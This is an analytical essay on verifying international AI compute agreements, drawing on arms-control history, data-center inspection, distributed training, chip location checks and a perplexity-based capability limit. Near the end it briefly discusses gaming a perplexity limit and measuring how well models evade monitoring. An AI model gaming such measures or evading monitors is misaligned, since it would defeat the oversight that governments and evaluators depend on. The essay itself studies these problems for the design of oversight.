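A government that doesn't intend to cheat might still leave a data center off its list because inspectors would see more there than the agreement required. For example, a hall that trains lawful models might also run work for an intelligence agency. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

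### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman start from the premise that two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing on limits than by racing to arm. They argue that the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a country can always let the other side in to look. With enough access, inspectors would catch any cheating, and neither side would have to trust the other.

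An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected country can safely give, the two sides cannot agree, even though both would gain from a deal.

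Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much monitoring deterrence requires. Suppose that a country secretly working on a banned weapon succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and that monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* the gain from having the weapon, and *k* the cost of trying. Leaving out a discount for delay, the country will comply if

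[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the country can expect to lose, either because monitors catch the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and the weapon becomes known. With hypothetical values of 20 for *S*, 100 for *G* and 1 for *k*, monitoring must catch at least 39 percent of attempts if λ is 0.1 and 94 percent if λ is 0.2. Data centers are a hard case by this measure, because a forbidden training run can start on chips that a large center already has.

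How much access a country can safely give depends on what else is at the site. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at the palaces and at the agency that guarded him. Senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, which Iraq turned out not to have. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between access and security, the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. That is hard to establish, since the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. A country's refusal to open a data hall could be misread just as easily.

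### Silos, mobile missiles, laboratories and data centers

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who look closely learn more about unrelated things.

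They apply these variables to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five, including drones and cyber weapons, were at some point both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". The only agreement covering any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The table extends their comparison to data centers:

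| Technology | Telling permitted from banned uses | Breadth of use | Checking in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy, since silos have no civilian use | Narrow | Satellites alone in the 1970s |
| Mobile missiles | Easy once found, but they move | Narrow for ICBMs, wider for shorter-range missiles | Satellites and restricted inspections |
| Biological facilities | Hard, since one fermenter can make vaccines or weapon agents | Very wide in civilian industry | No standing inspection system |
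| AI data centers | Fairly easy to see the building, hard to see its use | Wide in civilian life and growing in armed forces | No agreement yet |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and think efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. But they are considering military AI systems whose inner workings inspectors would need to see, and their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors. Inspectors would need less access to check a limit on the number of chips in listed buildings. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biology because they are conspicuous industrial sites that may serve both commercial and military customers. This seems right for an agreement about the size of a site, but the purpose of a training run is about as hard to see from outside as the contents of a fermenter.

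Distinguishability can also change. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted inspections, partly because Soviet ICBMs and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, the ICBMs were in silos while the space rockets remained at well-known launch sites, and the United States had stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the separation of the two kinds of rocket, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that focused on their differences. Both probably mattered, since a clear photograph of a silo was useful only because silos held nothing but missiles.

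An AI agreement could create a similar separation by keeping AI chips in their own buildings, away from military bases. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reflected the same concern. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases. For inspections, a data center's distance from military secrets may matter more than how close it is to a city.

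### What the missile treaties kept hidden

START I barred each side from publishing the other's coordinates and site diagrams without permission. This kept the details from the public, other governments and terrorists, but the rival still received all of them. The two sides could accept disclosing silo locations to each other because satellites had already found the silos. START I also let each side camouflage and disperse its mobile launchers, which relied on not being found to survive.

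The INF Treaty's negotiators also had to protect secrets inside factories. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related facilities at any time and place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

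The second round produced narrower inspections. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. The United States proposed monitoring one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty's inspectors also had a detector that could tell types of missile apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable instrument can yet show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. An agreement that only limits chips would not need one.

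START I's protections would do little for a data center, because they hid a mobile missile's position, its most valuable secret, and a data center's location is usually public. Inspectors would learn little that helps a rival plan to bomb it, since satellites can already see the cooling equipment and substations. Its most valuable secrets are mostly inside the building, where inspectors could learn much more that would help a thief or saboteur, such as how the network is arranged, how guards work and which halls run military jobs.

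The missile treaties also restricted concealment. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found seven bans on concealment and ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national sensors, all in treaties between two parties. An AI treaty with many members would have to extend these rules to countries that lack their own satellites and might gain less from the rules.

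### Protecting a campus that cannot move

A gigawatt campus cannot drive into a forest, but its owner can send copies of its models elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A link carrying 10 gigabits per second could copy it in

(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. Regular copies would keep an attack from wiping out months of training. They would not replace the chips, so the owner would need spare capacity at another site to continue the work.

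The building itself would need physical defenses or a promise that nobody will attack it. Under MAIM, data centers are meant to stay vulnerable, but owners want to protect equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, and defense planners want to protect any site their forces rely on.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, MAIM would probably make inspections harder to obtain. A government would be reluctant to admit inspectors who could report a site's weak points to a rival that had openly threatened to disable it. If both sides had exposed data centers, each could also be tempted to strike first to keep its own running. Fear of nuclear retaliation might restrain them, but it would also make MAIM's threats less believable.

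A promise not to attack declared sites might reconcile some of these aims. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the facilities and their coordinates. No inspectors check the lists. An AI agreement could go further and protect a site from attack and sabotage only while inspectors confirmed that it was complying. Owners would then have a reason to declare their data centers, because undeclared sites would remain unprotected.

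Such a promise would be weak protection in a war, so owners would still want defenses. The agreement could allow guards and defenses against a few drones but forbid defenses that could stop a large missile attack. Disputes over air-defense radars under the ABM Treaty suggest that this limit would be hard to police.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Daley argues that better sensors and monitoring software can leave less room for agreement. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a site's records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilize them. A rival could also store data that looks harmless now and analyze it years later with better tools. Vaynman (2021) had already made the general point in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always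 make arms control easier.

Suppose access is measured from 0 to 100. With today's tools, inspectors need at least 60 to deter cheating, and the inspected country can safely allow at most 70, so the two sides can agree on any level in between. Better software reduces what inspectors need to 50. But it also lets them learn more from each record, so the inspected country can now safely allow only 45, and agreement becomes impossible.

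Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about new sensors, because a country that can check from outside doesn't need to ask for access. That reasoning applies to better satellites, which can look for undeclared buildings without anyone's consent. Daley's warning applies more to records from inside a data center, which the owner must agree to provide.

Daley also expects politics to make the problem worse. A country worried about espionage withholds data, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the country more worried about espionage. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test ban debates, in which opponents pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. They were right, but building the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult, and how much of the remaining risk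 to accept was not a purely scientific question. No AI agreement exists to test his prediction against, so it is better read as a warning about design than as a forecast.

### Checking computations without seeing them

Daley proposes a remedy he calls "filterability": monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to verify what leaves the site. Several groups are trying to build systems that do this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that computer code can delete whatever an agreement doesn't require it to report, while a human inspector can't choose to forget what they saw.

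*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by Naci Cankaya of MIRI in June 2026, proposes one of the more detailed designs. Simple devices on the network cables would record the data passing in and out of the servers. The owner would keep the records, and the inspecting side would receive only a digital fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing readable.

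Later, the inspecting side picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner enters the matching records into a computer with no outside connection. The computer checks the records against the fingerprints, repeats the work, and releases only an answer in a form both sides have agreed on, such as whether the work followed the rules. The design relies on machines from different sources repeating the same calculations and comparing results, so it doesn't need a chip that both countries trust.

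Random checks keep the amount of data examined small. If the inspecting side checks one record in 1,000 and a secret project has left 5,000 forbidden ones, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

With only 100 forbidden records, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Both figures hold only if the devices miss nothing and repeating the work always exposes a violation. A mismatch might also come from a faulty chip, so the two countries would need a procedure for telling errors from cheating.

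Researchers have tested parts of such systems, but they have not tested a whole one against a hostile government. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated that organizations could inspect code together and run it on their private data without showing the data to each other. The demonstration used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data while the chip is working on it. Harack thinks the feature is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. For those secrets, he suggests a neutral data center that both countries oversee.

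*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a check that can detect whether a server has substituted a substantially different model for the one it declared. The check takes milliseconds rather than minutes, but it covers only finished models. Equivalent proofs for training still need research, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Daley mentions other work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that this doesn't show a whole system could withstand a state.

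A power meter reveals less than a copy of network traffic, but it is also weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, to estimate how much hidden computing could escape a meter. Its upper bound fell about twentyfold, from 1.16 to 0.059, as the analysis gave inspectors more information and assumed more about the owner. According to the paper, no verifier can do this today.

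Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya hopes to shorten the wait by fitting existing data centers with equipment made from available parts. The design is still a working draft, and it depends on strict physical security. Monitors would have to watch who enters the building and which machines they touch, and sensors would check for hidden radio or sound signals. Foreign monitors might see almost none of the site's data but still learn its layout and routines, which would help anyone planning to break in.

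## Computing that moves between sites

Inspectors who count the chips in a declared data center and watch what those chips do learn nothing about work the owner has sent elsewhere. An owner can ship the chips to another building, copy a model or a paused job over a network, or spread one training run over several sites. The table compares these moves with a missile launcher changing bases under START I:

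| What moves | Example | Time | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | One vehicle going to a new base | Up to 25 days | Official notice, a convoy, an empty shed |
| Chips | 10,000 H100s, about 160 metric tons | Days on the road, weeks to install | Freight records, new power and cooling equipment |
| Finished model | A 2-terabyte file | 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second | A burst of encrypted traffic |
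| Updates within one training run | Hundreds or thousands of gigabits per second for a very large model | Continuous for weeks | Heavy traffic between the same sites |

### Shipping chips to another building

START I's relocation rules would work fairly well for large shipments of chips. A common server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so moving 10,000 H100s means moving 1,250 servers, on roughly a dozen trucks. The drive might take a day or two, but technicians would need weeks to install, connect and test everything. The new building would need about 10 megawatts of power, and cooling to match, before the trucks arrived. Observers might notice the construction of those systems months before the move.

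The owner could report both addresses and the serial numbers, as the two countries did for missiles. Inspectors could compare the report with freight and customs records and electricity meter readings at both sites. Owners also earn nothing from chips in transit, so they have a commercial reason to move them rarely.

Small shipments are much harder to follow. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would allow outside declared facilities fill two servers and fit in a van. A dishonest owner could empty a declared hall one vanload at a time, so inspectors would have to rely on searching at the exits rather than watching the roads.

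### Copying a model or a paused job

In the 25 days that START I gave a launcher to reach its new base, a 10-gigabit link could send a 2-terabyte model

(25 × 86,400 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (2 × 10¹² × 8) = 1,350 times.

When a launcher moved between bases, one base's total fell by one and the other's rose by one. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the first site, and even a thorough inspection there might not reveal how many copies exist.

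A paused training run takes up more storage than a finished model because training software keeps several extra numbers for each parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, a run with a trillion parameters would fill 14 terabytes and take about three hours to send over the same link. Under START I, the inspected country had up to nine hours to bring inspectors to a site after they named it. With that much time, a developer could send a forbidden run elsewhere and switch the chips to ordinary work.

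START I dealt with this risk for missiles by giving their owner one hour to stop them from leaving a site after inspectors named it. An hour would be too long for data, since the 10-gigabit link could carry 4.5 terabytes in that time, enough for two copies of the finished model. Large sites often have much faster links. Monitors would therefore need recorders on the cables long before anyone announced an inspection. Even then, they would have trouble telling a transfer of the model from a backup.

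The number of free chips at the destination limits this kind of movement more than the network does. A run on 100,000 chips can continue at full speed only where another 100,000 are free, so a reliable count of chips would restrict where a large run could go even if nobody saw the transfer.

Counting chips would do much less to contain finished models, since running one copy may take only one or a few servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep a finished model's weights, the numbers set in training, inside one data center, and monitoring that data center closely. This would work best where the owner also wanted to keep the model from leaking, because a government that wanted extra copies could have someone carry one out on a pocket-sized drive.

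### Training one model at several sites

When a model is trained on many chips, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and works through different examples. After every step, the groups average their adjustments to keep the copies identical. If the groups were at different sites and the model had a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a site would send about 2 terabytes per step. If a step took five seconds, the link between sites would have to carry 3.2 terabits per second.

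Companies that own enough fiber can divide training between campuses. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater campus near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, about 1,070 km away, to train models across both. Neither company said in its announcement how much efficiency it lost by dividing the work.

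Google has developed a method that needs much less traffic, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the net change. A central computer combines the changes from all the sites and returns an updated model. If the sites in the example exchanged each part of the model once every 24 steps, the average traffic would fall to

3,200 ÷ 24 ≈ 133 gigabits per second.

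In a newer version, the sites don't have to wait for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested it with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. The resulting models did about as well as conventionally trained ones. In one comparison with 5-billion-parameter models, the new method averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and used roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth.

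Several groups have also trained models over ordinary networks:

| Model or project | Parameters (billions) | Participants and links |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | Approved participants, over the internet |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 | Approved participants, over the internet; unfinished in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | Open to anyone, over the internet |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips |
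| Google's decoupled test | 12 | Four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second |

The Google result comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which reports that the model matched one trained in a single data center while using 236 times less bandwidth. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its model as competitive with centrally trained ones and its training run as much larger than earlier runs over the internet.

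These runs are still small. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the amount used for INTELLECT-1, takes about 4 × 10²³ operations, at six operations per parameter for each token. A run of 10²⁶ operations is more than 200 times larger. Nobody in these projects has shown that the methods work equally well at that scale, although Douillard and colleagues found that their method performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew.

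Training over the internet can also be very slow. According to *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, the 330 machines took 40 days to train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. Sixteen H100s in one room, at half their rated speed, could have done the same work, about 2.6 × 10²² operations, in about 19 days. Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, still call training in one place the "gold standard", even though their employer, the DoubleZero Foundation, promotes a network for distributed computing.

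Pluralis-8B nevertheless shows a gap in site-based rules. The run was large enough to require supervision under MIRI's draft, which sets the threshold at 10²² operations, but a contributor with a few consumer chips would have had nothing to declare. Contributors joined and left throughout, and each machine held only part of the model. Inspectors who found one machine would have learned little about who was responsible for the whole run.

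Google's method also lets sites join a run partway through. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues started with four groups of chips and at times used as many as 16. This cut training time by 38 percent with no clear loss of quality. In another test, they mixed two generations of chips. A regulator could not assume that the same sites would still be taking part a month into a run, or that they would all use similar hardware.

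### Adding up the sites

The obvious remedy is to count linked sites as one, so that a developer cannot stay under a threshold by splitting a training run among them.

Nearly all data centers are connected in some way, so a rule that counted connected sites together would treat most of the world's computing as a single data center. A better rule would add up all the computation that goes into one model, wherever it takes place, and treat fast links between sites as a reason for closer checks. Daley describes a run spread across companies or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, distinct from finding a hidden cluster. Each host might accurately record its own share without knowing the total.

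Monitors could compare each site's records with its capacity, but small discrepancies would add up across many sites. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an unexplained 1 percent of capacity could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. Across 50 such sites, that would total about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a frontier model. The limit on unexplained capacity would therefore have to apply to a country's total as well as to each site.

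Small sites would also need attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. It predicts that a government that wants to break an agreement would prefer covert, highly distributed training, even though developers with nothing to hide would mostly use a few large data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also says that verification must rule out hidden data centers and large, decentralized collections of chips.

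### Limiting the links

Monitors could also restrict how much data enters and leaves a group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as one of the more promising options and gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but not training updates.

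The difference in traffic is large. If the 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, their answers would need 3.2 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would allow that, but transferring a 2-terabyte model would take 18 or 19 days. The limit would therefore slow both distributed training and the copying of models.

Limiting a data center's bandwidth would also get in the way of ordinary business. Customers who upload video need far more bandwidth than those who send text, and operators need to load new models and make backups. Monitors could open a faster link for approved transfers, but they would then have to check what passed through it.

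Researchers keep reducing how much data distributed training needs to send between sites, so a limit with little margin could become too loose within a few years. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because a site that only generates attempts can send them out as text. The site would still need to receive updated copies of the model occasionally, so the limit should cover both incoming and outgoing data.

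### Checking where chips are

The secret key that lets a chip prove its identity to inspectors can also help show where the chip is. Computers at known places send the chip a random number and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 500 km away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

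This is precise enough to show that a chip sold to a customer in Texas is not in Shanghai. It would be much less useful for telling Singapore from Johor Bahru, since 25 km of fiber adds only a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can vary by more. One advantage of this imprecision is that an owner can confirm which region a chip is in without giving its exact address.

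A thief who extracted the secret key could answer from anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the method's main weakness and says that fixing it would probably require better protection inside the chips. An owner could also disconnect a chip, and regulators would then need to find out whether it had broken, been put in storage or been moved to a secret cluster.

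Products and legislation so far have focused on smuggling. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. It planned to offer the software first for its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. U.S. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a companion bill followed in the House. The bills called for location checks on export-controlled advanced chips, starting within 180 days of enactment, and for sellers to report diverted chips.

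Neither the optional software nor the bills would be enough for a treaty. An owner who wanted to cheat would not install the software, and the bills dealt with American exports, not with Chinese chips in Chinese data centers. China would also have to trust the mechanism. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features.

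Even a perfect location check would only show whether hardware had moved. It could correctly place a chip in Abu Dhabi while the chip was running a model copied from California or taking part in a training run with sites in three other countries.

### Smaller clusters for the same result

A rule about large sites also weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need

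100,000 ÷ 6² ≈ 2,800

in two years, with the same chips and the same training time. The table extends the calculation and adds a slower rate for comparison:

| Years from now | Chips needed at sixfold a year | Chips needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 16,700 | 33,300 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 11,100 |
| 3 | 460 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 77 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 13 | 410 |

At sixfold a year, the task would fit on 10,000 chips in about 15 months. That is near the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find. The task would fall below MIRI's limit of 16 H100s in just under five years. These projections assume that the rate stays constant and that a cheater knows the best methods. Some methods may also help less on small clusters. But even at threefold a year, the task would fit on 10,000 chips only about ten months later.

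Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that the drift has already affected existing thresholds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records. Running at half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than four months.

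In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Some plans would publish better training methods, assuming that every cluster able to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less compute than planners thought, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since might cut this to 10²⁶. Even if that guess is right, a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as the ones governments were worried about when they set it.

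Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, similarly warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models and said that it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

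If progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of it. A treaty could lower its threshold automatically each year, but the countries would have to agree on a rate that nobody can measure precisely. If they chose sixfold and started at 10²⁶, the threshold would fall to about 5 × 10²³ after three years, bringing many more developers under supervision. If they chose too slow a rate, developers could train capable models below the threshold without supervision.

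### Limiting capability instead

A limit on what models can do would not depend on how many chips or sites a developer used. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

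Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*].

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. Developers usually measure the loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

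Loss is more informative than a count of operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A rule that counted only operations could have missed much of that change.

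On December 4, Kaplan (2026) praised loss as a research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports two further objections from Anthropic: a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

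The evidence for the first objection is strong. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Lorica reports a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. The test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to explain a 22-point difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

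Comparing laboratories would be harder still because, as Mowshowitz notes, scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily catch that, but could miss subtler versions.

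Larsen and colleagues, like Anthropic, worry that laboratories waiting at a limit could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit loosened or a company broke it, that company could catch up very quickly, and a thief could use the stored methods sooner. These methods would create the same breakout problem that spare missiles posed for the missile treaties.

They still favor the proposal because a delay is useful even if progress speeds up afterward, and laboratories could improve a flawed standard once they had one. Kaplan's objections are compatible with using loss as one measure among several. Anthropic's alternative combines tests of finished models with measures of how well the models evade monitoring and how much of the development of new AI they do. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes.

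The OpenAI proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. A treaty between rival governments would have to settle all three. Its inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model, since a state could present a weak one and keep a stronger one elsewhere, much as Russia chose which missile to display in 2019. To rule out a second model, inspectors would have to account for the chips that could have trained it.
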